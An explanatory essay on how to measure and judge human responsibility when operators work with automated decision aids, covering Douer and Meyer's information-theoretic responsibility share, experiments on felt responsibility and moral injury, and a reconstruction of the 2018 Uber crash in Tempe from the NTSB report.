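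- For both of them, readings from targets and from other objects follow normal curves that have the same width and partly overlap.
- Both attach the same costs and benefits to right and wrong decisions.
- The operator knows how reliable the machine is and combines its classification with her own observation perfectly.
- Nobody learns, tires or runs out of time.

Under these assumptions, the operator's share depends mainly on how the machine's detection sensitivity compares with the operator's. Sensitivity is measured by d′, which reflects how well each can tell danger from safety. Testers can use the same measure at the delivery desk.

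| Machine's sensitivity | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third of the operator's | Close to 1 |
| Equal to the operator's, both low | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Equal to the operator's, both high | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| More than twice the operator's | Below 0.2 |
| More than three times the operator's | Close to 0 |

An ideal operator with a poor machine relies on her own observation, even if that is also poor. Her share is therefore larger when she and the machine are both weak detectors than when both are strong. Improving the machine lowers her share even if she and her job stay the same. Douer and Meyer conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading, because the human may make the final decision on every attack and still contribute almost nothing to the outcome.

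The share rises again when the operator and the machine's designers disagree about how bad each kind of error is. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, her share is below 10% if both use similar evidence thresholds for attacking, but between 40% and 50% if their thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten. At the delivery desk, this could happen if engineers tuned the software for speed, so that it recommended going unless danger was almost certain. An operator who cared more about cyclists would often overrule it, even though she is no better at detecting danger than before. Her larger share would then reflect a dispute about values, which the company should settle directly.

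In this model, the operator's share is the same whether she is in the loop or on the loop. She decides to attack or abort in both arrangements, which differ only in which of the two happens if she does nothing. Douer and Meyer point out that this holds only if one ignores time. Suppose the operator in the delivery example is too busy to answer a random half of the 1,000 alerts. On the loop, the machine's recommendation goes ahead whenever she does not answer, and her share falls from 0.38 to 0.23. In the loop, the vehicle waits whenever she does not answer, and the same formula, applied to what the vehicles do, gives 0.84. Her share rises even though her influence has not grown, because the formula counts everything that the recommendation does not explain as hers, including the stops that happened because she was too busy to answer.

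### Two laboratory experiments

Real operators are not ideal. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the model's predictions with how students at Tel Aviv University behaved and how they rated their own contribution. The students played quality inspectors who had to decide whether a rectangle on a screen represented a good item or a defective one. Defective items, which made up 40% of the total, were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green signal showed the machine's classification. Students lost two points for accepting a defective item and one for rejecting a good one.

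In the first experiment, 30 of 60 students had an easy version of the task (d′ = 2.3) and the other 30 had a hard one (d′ = 1). Everyone worked with a weak machine that classified 69% of items correctly and an accurate one that classified 87% correctly. They did 100 trials with each machine, and the first 50 were practice.

In the second experiment, 30 other students did the hard version with two machines that were equally good at telling the items apart. One was set to weigh errors as the students did. The other reflected different priorities on the part of its engineers, and it flagged 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of good ones.

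| Task | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share | Self-rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Accurate, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Accurate, different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, measured shares correlated with predicted shares at 0.98 and with self-ratings at 0.943. The model predicts which arrangements leave people more influence. It also predicted the less obvious result that people would take back control from an accurate machine whose priorities differed from their own.

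However, a correlation of six averages does not show that the predictions were accurate, because it would be just as high if every measured share were 20 points above its prediction. The measured share exceeded the prediction in five of the six conditions, and the average difference over all six was 16 points. The largest error came when students with the hard task had an accurate machine that shared their priorities. The model predicted a share of 12%, and the students' shares were 46% and 43%.

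These students trusted themselves too much, the opposite of automation bias, and it made their work worse. In the first experiment, the combined sensitivity of student and machine in this condition was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone. The students would have done better by ignoring the rectangle and following the signal. Most of their additional influence therefore consisted of overruling a more accurate machine.

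The students, most of them engineering undergraduates, learned after every trial whether they had been right. A delivery operator may never hear what happened after a manoeuvre, so her sense of her own contribution could be much less accurate than theirs.

The first formula in the paper on the experiments contains a misprint. It gives the share as (H(X,Y) − H(X)) / H(X), where H(X,Y) is the joint entropy of the operator's choice and the recommendation. The correct version, which appears in the paper on the model that a journal published in 2020, is

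share = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X).

In the delivery example, H(X,Y) is 1.2225 bits and H(Y) is 0.8813, so the numerator is again 0.3412. The misprinted formula also gives 0.38, because the operator stops vehicles about as often as the machine recommends it. The formulas give different results when those rates differ. For an operator who stops a random 5% of vehicles, the misprinted formula gives an impossible share of 3.1. The misprint does not seem to have affected the results, because the correct formula reproduces the predicted 73% for the machine with different priorities, whereas the misprinted one gives about 48%.

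### What scores of 0 and 1 mean

Suppose five operators receive the same 1,000 recommendations, 300 to stop and 700 to go.

| What the operator does | Share |
|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation without looking at the image | 0 |
| Studies every image carefully and agrees every time | 0 |
| Does the opposite of every recommendation | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 |
| Lets every vehicle go | Undefined (0/0) |

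The careful operator and the one who never looks get the same score because their decision logs are identical. The operator who reverses every recommendation changes all 1,000 outcomes, but anyone who sees the recommendation can predict her decision perfectly. The operator who decides by coin toss gets the highest possible score, even though she ignores both the machine and the street.

The score also does not depend on whether the operator's decisions are right. The operator in the main example departed from the recommendation in 65 cases. Her share is 0.38 whether those departures prevented 35 collisions and 30 needless delays or caused 35 needless delays and 30 collisions.

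Douer and Meyer's measure also gives almost no weight to a veto that the operator rarely needs. Suppose the software makes one dangerous recommendation in 10,000 alerts, and the operator catches it. Her share over those alerts is about 0.002, although she may have saved someone's life. An older measure by Chockler and Halpern, which Douer and Meyer discuss, applies to a single outcome. Her responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before a different choice by her would have changed the outcome. When she approves a manoeuvre that she could have stopped on her own, N is 0 and her responsibility is 1, however often she agrees with the machine. Douer and Meyer set this measure aside because they wanted an average over many uncertain future events to help designers. But it is more relevant than theirs for an operator who had a working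 veto and approved a fatal manoeuvre.

The company should therefore investigate a share near 0, because a careful operator, a careless one and one who has no time to look can all produce it. The company can stage errors to tell which kind of operator it has. It should not set a target for the share, since it could meet the target by buying worse software. In the experiments' hard task, replacing the accurate machine with the weak one raises an ideal operator's share from 12% to 69% but lowers the combined sensitivity from 2.3 to 1.3.

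The result also depends on what the company records as the machine's contribution. The original delivery software proposed manoeuvres but never recommended waiting. If Y is "go" every time, knowing it removes no uncertainty about the operator's decision, and any operator who rejects even one proposal scores 1. To avoid this, the company would also have to record what the software detected and how confident it was, as the general formula requires.

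### A control room in a dairy

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the measure to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor signals that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports a full container as empty.

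An alert is correct 99.975% of the time, and operators estimated that they could judge a container's state correctly 90% of the time without the sensor. Even if the operator believes there is still milk inside, the chance that the container is empty is about 99.8%. Flushing milk away costs 5,040 shekels on average, and going to check costs 750 in lost production, so the cheapest policy is to press the button every time. The sensor then determines everything the operator does, so his share is 0.

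The researchers described an incident to five people at the factory. An operator had obeyed a false alert on a busy morning, and milk worth 10,000 shekels was lost. The factory's control-room operator thought the operator in the story had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the operator in the story fully responsible, and the quality manager, the chief financial officer and a production worker gave similar answers. The supervisor in the story had filled the container involved half an hour earlier, and the real supervisor said the operator could have called to ask.

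Five opinions from one factory are anecdotal, as the researchers acknowledge. But the case shows how far a score of 0 can support an argument about blame. The score does not rule out that the operator caused the loss, because the milk would have been fine if he had not pressed the button. It also does not address the supervisor's complaint, since the calculation compared only flushing and walking to the container, and left out phoning.

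The underlying figures are a better defence. With one false alert in 4,000, calling before every flush would save an average of about 1.3 shekels of milk and detergent per call. Few employers would want an operator to phone a busy colleague more than a hundred times a day for that. A simpler precaution would be to show on the screen when each container was last filled. A container normally lasts four hours, so an "empty" alert after 30 minutes would look suspicious. Adding that display is the job of the control room's designer.

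### When the operator and the machine see the same things

The formula does not distinguish an operator who follows the machine from one who agrees with it because both are right. Suppose 30% of street scenes are dangerous, and the software and the operator each judge 95% of scenes correctly, with independent errors. The company hides the software's recommendation from her, so her decisions are entirely her own. Her share is still only 0.49, because she and the software respond to the same streets, so an observer can predict much of what she does from the software's output.

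For the same reason, one of Douer and Meyer's mathematical results is too general. They state that the operator's share approaches 1 as her sensitivity becomes many times greater than the machine's. That is true if the machine is nearly useless, but a nearly perfect operator will still often agree with a fairly good machine. With the weak machine from the experiments, even a perfect operator's share would be about 0.89.

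Shared information makes the problem worse. The weapon model assumes that the operator and the machine observe different properties, but the delivery operator sees the same camera image as the software. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats this overlap as a variable separate from the AI's capability. In its model, the person and the AI draw on a common pool of cues, and the AI's value to the person depends on how much it adds to what she already knows. If a cyclist is outside the image, the operator and the software will both miss him, and the log will look as though she had deferred to the software.

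The formula credits all such agreement to the machine, which is a choice. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) makes the opposite choice for texts and other content that people produce with AI. It defines the human contribution as the information the output shares with the human's input, divided by the output's total information. For an operator with the final say, that ratio would always be 1, because the outcome is whatever she chose.

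An experiment can separate influence from agreement better than either formula. The company could show its operators recorded scenes at the test desk, sometimes with the software's recommendation, sometimes without it, and sometimes with it reversed. The amount their decisions change with the recommendation shows how much the software influences them, and operators whose decisions stay the same are judging the street for themselves.

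### Changing behaviour and single events

The share is an average, so it describes an operator well only if her behaviour is stable. Suppose she works as in the main example for the first half of her shift, with a share of 0.38, and then tires and follows every recommendation. Her share for the whole shift is 0.23, which describes neither half. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, suggest limiting the calculation to periods in which behaviour does not change. The delivery company could calculate the share for each hour of the shift, pooling data from many days to get enough alerts. If the share fell steadily during the shift, the company would have a reason to schedule an earlier break.

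Nobody can calculate the operator's share for a single past event, because one decision does not show how often the operator would have decided differently. The injured cyclist's lawyer could show that the share over the past year was 0.02, but not its value at the moment the operator approved the manoeuvre. Douer and Meyer propose separate measures for single events, including one for whether the action was reasonable given what the operator knew.

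### Measures for movement, control and blame

The entropy measure works with a short list of possible actions, such as stop and go, but traffic involves continuous movement. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure for this case. It compares how many safe movements one road user has left after another moves with how many there would have been if the other had moved as people normally expect. Suppose 80% of the ways a cyclist could steer, brake or accelerate would avoid a collision if the delivery vehicle waited behind the lorry, but only 20% do once it pulls out. Pulling out removes (80 − 20)/80 of the cyclist's safe options, so the vehicle's causal responsibility for the cyclist's path is 0.75.

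Unlike the entropy measure, this measure can be applied to one moment on one street. It doesn't show whether the operator or the software made the vehicle pull out, so an investigator would still have to establish that. The result also depends on which movement counts as normal. The measure can fail when two vehicles block a cyclist together, because each vehicle's figure is 0 if either alone would have blocked the cyclist. George and colleagues tested the measure on simulated scenes. They treat it only as a first step and would judge knowledge and motives separately.

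Other researchers doubt that one number is enough. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, derives several measures of driving behaviour from the proposed properties of meaningful human control and relates them to what drivers perceive. For the delivery desk, a comparable set might include the operator's share, the proportion of staged dangers she stops and the proportion of safe manoeuvres she rejects. If her share were low but she stopped most of the staged dangers, that would suggest that both she and the software perform well.

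Assigning blame requires comparing what a person did with what they should have done. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object to methods that assign more blame to whoever contributes more. They define an action's blameworthiness as how much it raises the probability of a bad outcome compared with an alternative action. If an operator would let through 50% of dangerous manoeuvres by tossing a coin and 5% by following the software, tossing the coin has a blameworthiness of 0.45. An operator who overrules the software only to prevent collisions has a blameworthiness of 0, although her share of influence is above 0.

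This fits ordinary judgements of blame much better than the entropy measure, but the rules that Qi and colleagues add for particular incidents can be harsh. Under one of them, a person who decides a case referred by the AI is responsible for a bad outcome if it would have been just as bad had people handled every case without AI. At the delivery desk, the operator would then be responsible for hitting a cyclist whom nobody could have seen in the image.

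## Checking how responsible operators feel

Some operators would judge themselves just as harshly. The delivery operator may feel guilty about a cyclist who never appeared in her image, while a colleague may feel little responsibility for a collision he could have prevented, because the software had proposed the manoeuvre. Operators can feel more or less responsible than they are, and a designer has reason to worry about both errors.

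People who feel too little responsibility may take less care over what they let a machine do. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarises 13 experiments in which more than 8,000 participants acted less honestly when they delegated tasks to an AI. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in dividing money gave the other person significantly less, and those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. The effect may be weaker for a delivery operator, who has less to gain because her only reward is a shorter queue.

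An operator who blames herself for harm she could not have prevented may suffer for years. She may also learn the wrong lesson, such as to look harder at images that never showed the danger.

### Taking more blame beside an AI

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* that people took more of the blame when their partner was an AI than when it was a human colleague.

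In their first study, 302 English speakers recruited online imagined working in a two-member team that approved bank loans. Half were paired with an AI system and the rest with a human colleague. In the scenario, customers complained of discrimination, and an internal audit found the team responsible. Participants were not told which member had made the mistake. They divided responsibility using a slider from 0 ("I am not responsible") to 100 ("I am responsible"). The average was 47.8 with an AI partner and 40.8 with a human one.

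Three more studies used similar stories, and in some of them participants judged another employee instead of themselves.

| Study | People | Who was judged | Team's mistake | Score with AI partner | Score with human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Oneself | Discrimination | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 | 602 | Another employee | Falsified finances | About 65 | 51.4 |
| 2 | (same study) | Another employee | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 |
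| 3 | 296 | Oneself | Loans too large to repay | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 601 | Oneself | Discrimination | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 | (same study) | Another employee | Discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 |

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived autonomy. People see an AI as working within limits that others have set, so they regard its human partner as the one who could have questioned or overruled a decision. In the second study, ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points that separated the two kinds of team. The researchers found no sign that people took the blame because AI threatened their self-worth, or because they thought the AI had less of a mind. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their earlier answer.

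The slider also makes the result harder to interpret. Any blame participants took on themselves reduced their partner's share, so the scores may only mean that people blame an AI less than they would blame a colleague. In the first study, the average participant still assigned slightly more than half of the responsibility to the AI. Answers varied more with an AI partner (a standard deviation of 33, against 24), which suggests that people disagreed about how much blame a machine can take. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and all four used an imaginary bank.

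Nyilasy and colleagues think that an even split would have been right, since nothing in the stories incriminated either member. This assumes that an AI can bear half of the moral responsibility, which Porter and colleagues deny. If Porter and colleagues are right, the AI's half belongs to people such as the bank's managers and the software's developers, and the slider offered no way to assign it to them.

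A preregistered experiment with real decisions and money at stake supports the narrower reading, that people blame machines less than they blame humans in the same position, but the difference it found is very small. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), evaluators judged people who had received advice from an AI or a human. When someone had followed selfish advice, evaluators gave an AI adviser a responsibility score of 35.7 and a human adviser 37.8.

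### Feeling less responsible with automation

Other experiments found that automation reduces people's sense of responsibility. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers in Brussels played drone operators. In each trial, they decided whether to attack a group of enemies, sometimes with civilians nearby and sometimes after seeing an AI's recommendation. They then saw the outcome and rated how responsible they felt for their decision, from −100 to 100.

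The average responsibility rating was 69.1 with the AI and 75.2 without it. It was also lower when participants had four seconds to decide (70.8) than when they had 15 (73.3). These differences are small on a 200-point scale, and participants felt largely responsible throughout. *Split-Second Decisions*, which also put cadets and officers in the role of drone operators, included AI suggestions that were obviously wrong. Participants again felt less responsible with the AI, but they seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI made a mistake.

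Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied a task closer to the delivery desk. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone on ten flights. When the drone got into trouble, for instance in bad weather, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Some participants could choose any of the six. For others, a simulated AI greyed out actions as unsafe and left four, two or one.

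After the last flight, which always ended in a crash, people who could select only one action felt less responsible than those who could choose from two, four or six. Those three groups did not differ significantly, so even one alternative seems enough to make people feel responsible. Participants with a single action could still reject it, but they did so in only about 3% of decisions, probably because rejecting it could not save the drone. The delivery operator's power to reject a manoeuvre is more useful, as long as the vehicle can wait safely.

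It is unclear whether people with one action blamed the system instead. Faas and colleagues report in their results that these people rated the system's responsibility differently from people with six actions, but they do not mention this difference in their abstract.

Psychologists also study the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) had 43 students inflate virtual balloons. Each pump earned a little money, but a burst balloon earned nothing. Once inflation had started, the computer kept pumping until the student stopped it. At the lowest level of automation, the student chose when to start and which key to press. At the highest, the computer started on its own. Average ratings of felt control fell from 5.12 to 3.77 out of 7 as automation increased. *The Sense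 of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) similarly reports that users' sense of agency fell as an assistive robot became more autonomous.

The students took slightly less risk when their sense of agency was weaker. They stopped after 20.5 pumps on average when the computer started the balloon, compared with 21.7 when they started it themselves with a key the computer had specified. In another experiment, with 51 students, more reliable warnings that a balloon might burst increased both felt control and risk-taking. An operator who reports feeling little control may therefore be more cautious than one who feels fully in charge.

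### Why the findings differ

Much of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human partner, while Salatino and colleagues compared AI advice with no advice. Suppose an operator would rate her responsibility at 80 out of 100 when working alone, 60 with an AI and 50 with a colleague. She would feel less responsible with the AI than alone, but more responsible than with a colleague. Researchers could test this by giving operators the same task under all three arrangements.

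The operator's role also matters. In the loan stories, the human was unconstrained and participants thought of the AI as the constrained member of the team, whereas in the drone experiment the AI constrained the human. In both cases, people seem to have assigned more responsibility to whoever looked free to choose. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect might reverse if the AI had broad authority and the human had to follow a procedure. The delivery operator would then feel more responsible when the software offers her several workable manoeuvres than when it leaves her a single button. The effect might also shrink as people get used to software agents that plan and carry out long tasks on their own.

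People's answers can also depend on when researchers ask. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) measured both people's immediate feeling of agency and their later judgement of it. They measured the immediate feeling through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a deliberate action and its effect as closer together in time than they were.

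In Didion and colleagues' second experiment, 50 people played a simple game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose points. In some rounds, the player pressed an arrow key, the computer's voice repeated the direction, and the ghost moved. In others, the player pressed the space bar and the computer chose a direction at random. Players underestimated the time between their key press and the voice by about 42 milliseconds, after adjustment for the length of the delay, but did not underestimate the time between the voice and the ghost's movement. Didion and colleagues conclude that players felt immediate agency over the computer's response but not over the final outcome. They also found no sense of agency over the outcome in an earlier experiment with 36 people.

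After a series of rounds, the researchers asked players directly whether they had caused the movement. Players mostly said they had if they had chosen the direction, and mostly denied it if the computer had. These later judgements were more accurate than the immediate measure, which did not differ significantly between the arrow keys and the space bar. Intentional binding may be a poor measure here, since the delay before the ghost moved began with the computer's action, not the player's. Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2025), in *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, call it a debated measure and found that it can weaken as people learn a task. According to *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, it reflects the sense of agency in pairs of people but not when a person works with a computer.

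Timing cannot explain the whole disagreement, because both the loan studies and the military experiment asked people after the outcome. The loan studies also differed in asking people only to imagine a mistake. These participants had done nothing and lost nothing by accepting blame, whereas a real loan officer who expects to be dismissed might accept less blame. The drone operators did make decisions, but nobody died in their simulated attacks. The best evidence of how people feel after real harm comes from soldiers and health workers.

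### Moral injury

Moral injury is the lasting distress of having taken part in what one believes was wrong. *Types of decorations, their social meaning and influence on moral injury* compares two common definitions. Brett Litz and colleagues focus on people who commit, fail to prevent or witness acts that violate their deepest moral beliefs. Jonathan Shay focuses on betrayal by someone with legitimate authority when the stakes are high. The delivery operator could suffer both kinds of injury, feeling guilty about approving the manoeuvre and angry at the company that assigned her eight vehicles and gave her no rear view.

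People who follow the rules can still suffer moral injury. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* gives the example of health workers who ration life-saving treatment during a mass-casualty event. They may follow medical ethics exactly and still believe they wronged the patients they turned away. Symptoms of moral injury include persistent guilt and shame, withdrawal from other people, and loss of meaning in life or work. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) often occurs alongside moral injury, but it centres on fear after a threat to life, as *The therapeutic role of self-transcendence in moral injury recovery* explains.

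Drone crews are an informative case because they are usually far from danger but can see on screen what their strikes do to people. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, cite a study in which 8.2% of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within 24 months, compared with a typical range of 10% to 18% for deployed combat troops. Xue and colleagues also write that PTSD is at least as common among drone operators as among some combat troops, but the figures they cite do not support this.

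Counting PTSD diagnoses may miss some distress, because operators who were never in danger may not meet the criteria and others may hide their symptoms. Crews that carry out strikes report more guilt, shame and brooding afterwards than crews that only watch, although their rates of diagnosed PTSD may not differ. This fits the idea that taking part in a killing causes moral distress that PTSD rates do not measure.

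Estimates of how common moral injury is vary widely. Of the 504 Swedish veterans in *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury* who reported a morally challenging situation during deployment, only eight (1.6%) scored above the cut-off for moral injury. *Prevalence of occupational moral injury and post-traumatic embitterment disorder*, which pooled earlier studies, found clinically relevant signs in 45% of health professionals, using a different scale. The groups and questionnaires differ too much for either figure to predict what will happen to a delivery operator. The company should offer her support after an accident without assuming that she will become ill.

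Taking the blame for an AI's mistake could plausibly cause moral injury, since self-blame is central to one of the definitions, but these studies do not show that it does. Nyilasy and colleagues recorded only what people said about an imaginary case. To find out, researchers would have to follow operators for months after real accidents.

### What designers can do with the ratings

Devitt proposes treating felt responsibility as a matter of workplace health and safety. An organisation would look for operators who have become detached from their work and for those who feel overly responsible for technology they only partly control. The delivery company could ask operators how responsible they feel, both at the test desk and after real incidents. It should ask about the decision and the outcome separately. It should also include managers and designers among the people who might share responsibility,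 because a slider between the operator and the software would leave them out.

The ratings become useful when the company compares them with what an operator could have done. Suppose an operator says she was entirely responsible for a cyclist's injury, but a replay shows that the cyclist never appeared on her screen. The company should show her the replay, tell her which of its own decisions put the cyclist at risk, and offer counselling. If another operator feels hardly responsible for manoeuvres that he had the time and information to reject, the company should find out why. He may be bored, or have learned that his manager dislikes rejections.

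Designers can also try to make operators feel more responsible. Didion and colleagues suggest adding friction, such as a pause that makes people reflect before they give an instruction. *Tempted to cheat*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, calls for interfaces that make it harder to shift responsibility to the machine. At a busy desk, a pause before every alert would lengthen the queue, so the company should save it for weightier decisions, such as whether vehicles may use a street's cycle lane all afternoon. It should also make sure that the operator can act on her doubts, because otherwise the pause will only make her feel worse about harm she cannot prevent.

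Ratings cannot show who was in control, because they can change when control stays the same. In the loan stories, the participant's part in the mistake was the same whether the partner was an AI or a colleague. In the balloon experiment, students could stop the inflation at any moment, however it had started. *Rethinking personhood and agency* notes that people can feel in control when they are not, or not feel in control when they are central to what happens. Self-ratings did rise and fall with measured influence in the classification experiments, where students learned after every trial whether they had been right. But the health professionals in the triage study felt in control while misunderstanding whose advice they were following.

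The drone experiment illustrates the danger of relying on operators' ratings of their own responsibility. On the last flight, every available action led to a crash, so people with six actions were no more able to prevent it than people with one. Those with six still felt more responsible, although some may have been thinking of earlier crashes they could have avoided. A company that rewarded high ratings could therefore raise them by adding buttons that don't help prevent crashes, and its operators would feel more responsible without having any more control.

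## Judging fault after harm

However responsible an operator feels, other people will judge her after a serious accident. They usually know how it ended before they learn how it began, which makes the danger look more obvious than it was. They are more likely to be fair if they answer five questions in order:

1. What happened, second by second?
2. What did the operator know, and what could she do?
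3. Was her decision reasonable?
4. Who created the conditions in which she made it?
5. How should the people at fault share the blame?

If the first two answers show that nobody in the operator's position could have prevented the harm, investigators can stop examining her and start examining whoever designed her job.

The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a good practice case because it is so well documented. On the evening of 18 March, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a Volvo XC90, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat alone in the driver's seat. Most of the facts below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent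 future ones. It does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | The classification changes to "other", an unknown object standing still |
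| 4.2 | It changes back to "vehicle", and the software soon predicts that this vehicle will drive along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | It alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It changes to "bicycle", and the software again predicts travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It changes to "other", partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It changes to "bicycle", fully in the car's path, and steering around it is no longer possible |
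| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It tracked her for 4.4 seconds before it registered an emergency.

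Even then, Uber's automated car did not brake immediately. The engineers had worried that false alarms would make it swerve or brake violently when it didn't need to, so in an emergency the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash, not merely to reduce its severity. The engineers had also limited its braking to about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. Stopping in time would have required harder braking than the limit allowed, so the software sounded the alert and began to slow the car gently.

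An operator who waited for the alert had a fifth of a second to react, which is too little time for anyone. But the operator's job was to watch the road and act without an alert.

### What the operator could have done

Uber's dashboard video shows Herzberg only about two seconds before the impact. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, the operator told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". The video is misleading, because investigators who visited the road at the same hour could see much better than the camera had. In a police test, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph saw a colleague in dark clothes, holding a bicycle, from 637 feet away. The officer was driving slowly and expected to see someone, so the test overstates how far away the operator could have noticed Herzberg, but even a much shorter distance would have made her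 visible earlier than the video suggests.

The NTSB took into account that the car was leaving a curve when the radar detected Herzberg, and that drivers in a curve tend to watch their own lane. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see her and start reacting. This seems cautious, because the estimate subtracts the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before impact, as though the car would keep its full speed while braking. At the deceleration the NTSB assumed, a car going 44 mph stops in about 70 feet, which it would cover in 1.1 seconds without braking. A driver who saw Herzberg on leaving the curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, would therefore have had about 2.8 seconds to start braking hard. The operator looked up about one second before impact, too late to stop even with an instant reaction.

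She also knew what to look for, because her training had covered the software's limits and included dummies that played jaywalking pedestrians. She and other operators said they often encountered real jaywalkers. Uber instructed operators to watch the road with their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

The operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Records from a streaming service show that a television programme played on her account throughout the trip. Uber banned phone use at the wheel and treated it as grounds for dismissal.

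The Uber safety driver was not watching the road just before the crash, but what she was looking at is less certain. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log shows no interaction near the time of the crash. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading a company messaging app on a work phone on her knee, while a television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She pleaded guilty, so no trial tested this account. If it is true, reading Uber's messages conflicted with following its safety rules, and the company deserves more of the blame.

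### Measuring whether an action was reasonable

A reasonable decision can end badly, and an unreasonable one can turn out well. Douer and Meyer propose a score for a single past decision that depends on what the person knew at the time and ignores the outcome. It compares the action she took, *a*, with the best action available, *a\**:

reasonableness = e^U(a) / e^U(a\*) = e^−(U(a\*) − U(a)).

U is the expected value of an action, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. The best action scores 1, and the worse an action is by comparison, the closer its score is to 0. The formula comes from models of choice in which people usually pick the option with the highest value.

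In Douer and Meyer's example, a warning system flags an item as a target, and on that evidence alone the item is 72% likely to be one. Based only on the operator's own observation, the chance is 1%. Weighing both correctly gives 8%, so she rejects the item. It was a target, and the mistake has serious consequences, but her decision scores 1 because rejecting was the better choice given the evidence.

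They also measure how much of the information behind a decision came from the operator. They compare her final estimate with the one she would have reached using only the machine's evidence and the one she would have reached using only her own. The closer her final estimate is to the one based on the machine's evidence, the lower her share. In the example, her share is 79%. A delivery operator whose only evidence about the road behind the vehicle is a label reading "clear" has a share of 0, and investigators should then ask who was responsible for the label.

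The reasonableness score depends on the units used to measure costs, a flaw that matters for judging fault. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a person is in a vehicle's path. Hitting the person costs 10, and a needless stop costs 1. Going ahead has an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and stopping has an expected cost of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The difference is 1.2, so going ahead scores e^−1.2, or about 0.30. If the investigators multiply every cost by ten, as they might by switching to another currency, the difference becomes 12 and the score drops to about 0.000006, even though the danger and the decision are the same.

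| Cost of hitting someone | Cost of a needless stop | Reasonableness of going ahead | Is stopping worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.89 | Yes |
| 10 | 1 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 100 | 10 | 0.000006 | Yes |

One could therefore describe the same decision as nearly reasonable or as very unreasonable. Douer and Meyer observe that almost all their scores are close to 0 or 1 and attribute this to the exponential function, but their choice of units also contributes. In their example, accepting the item scores about 0, but it would have scored 0.20 if they had divided all the payoffs by ten.

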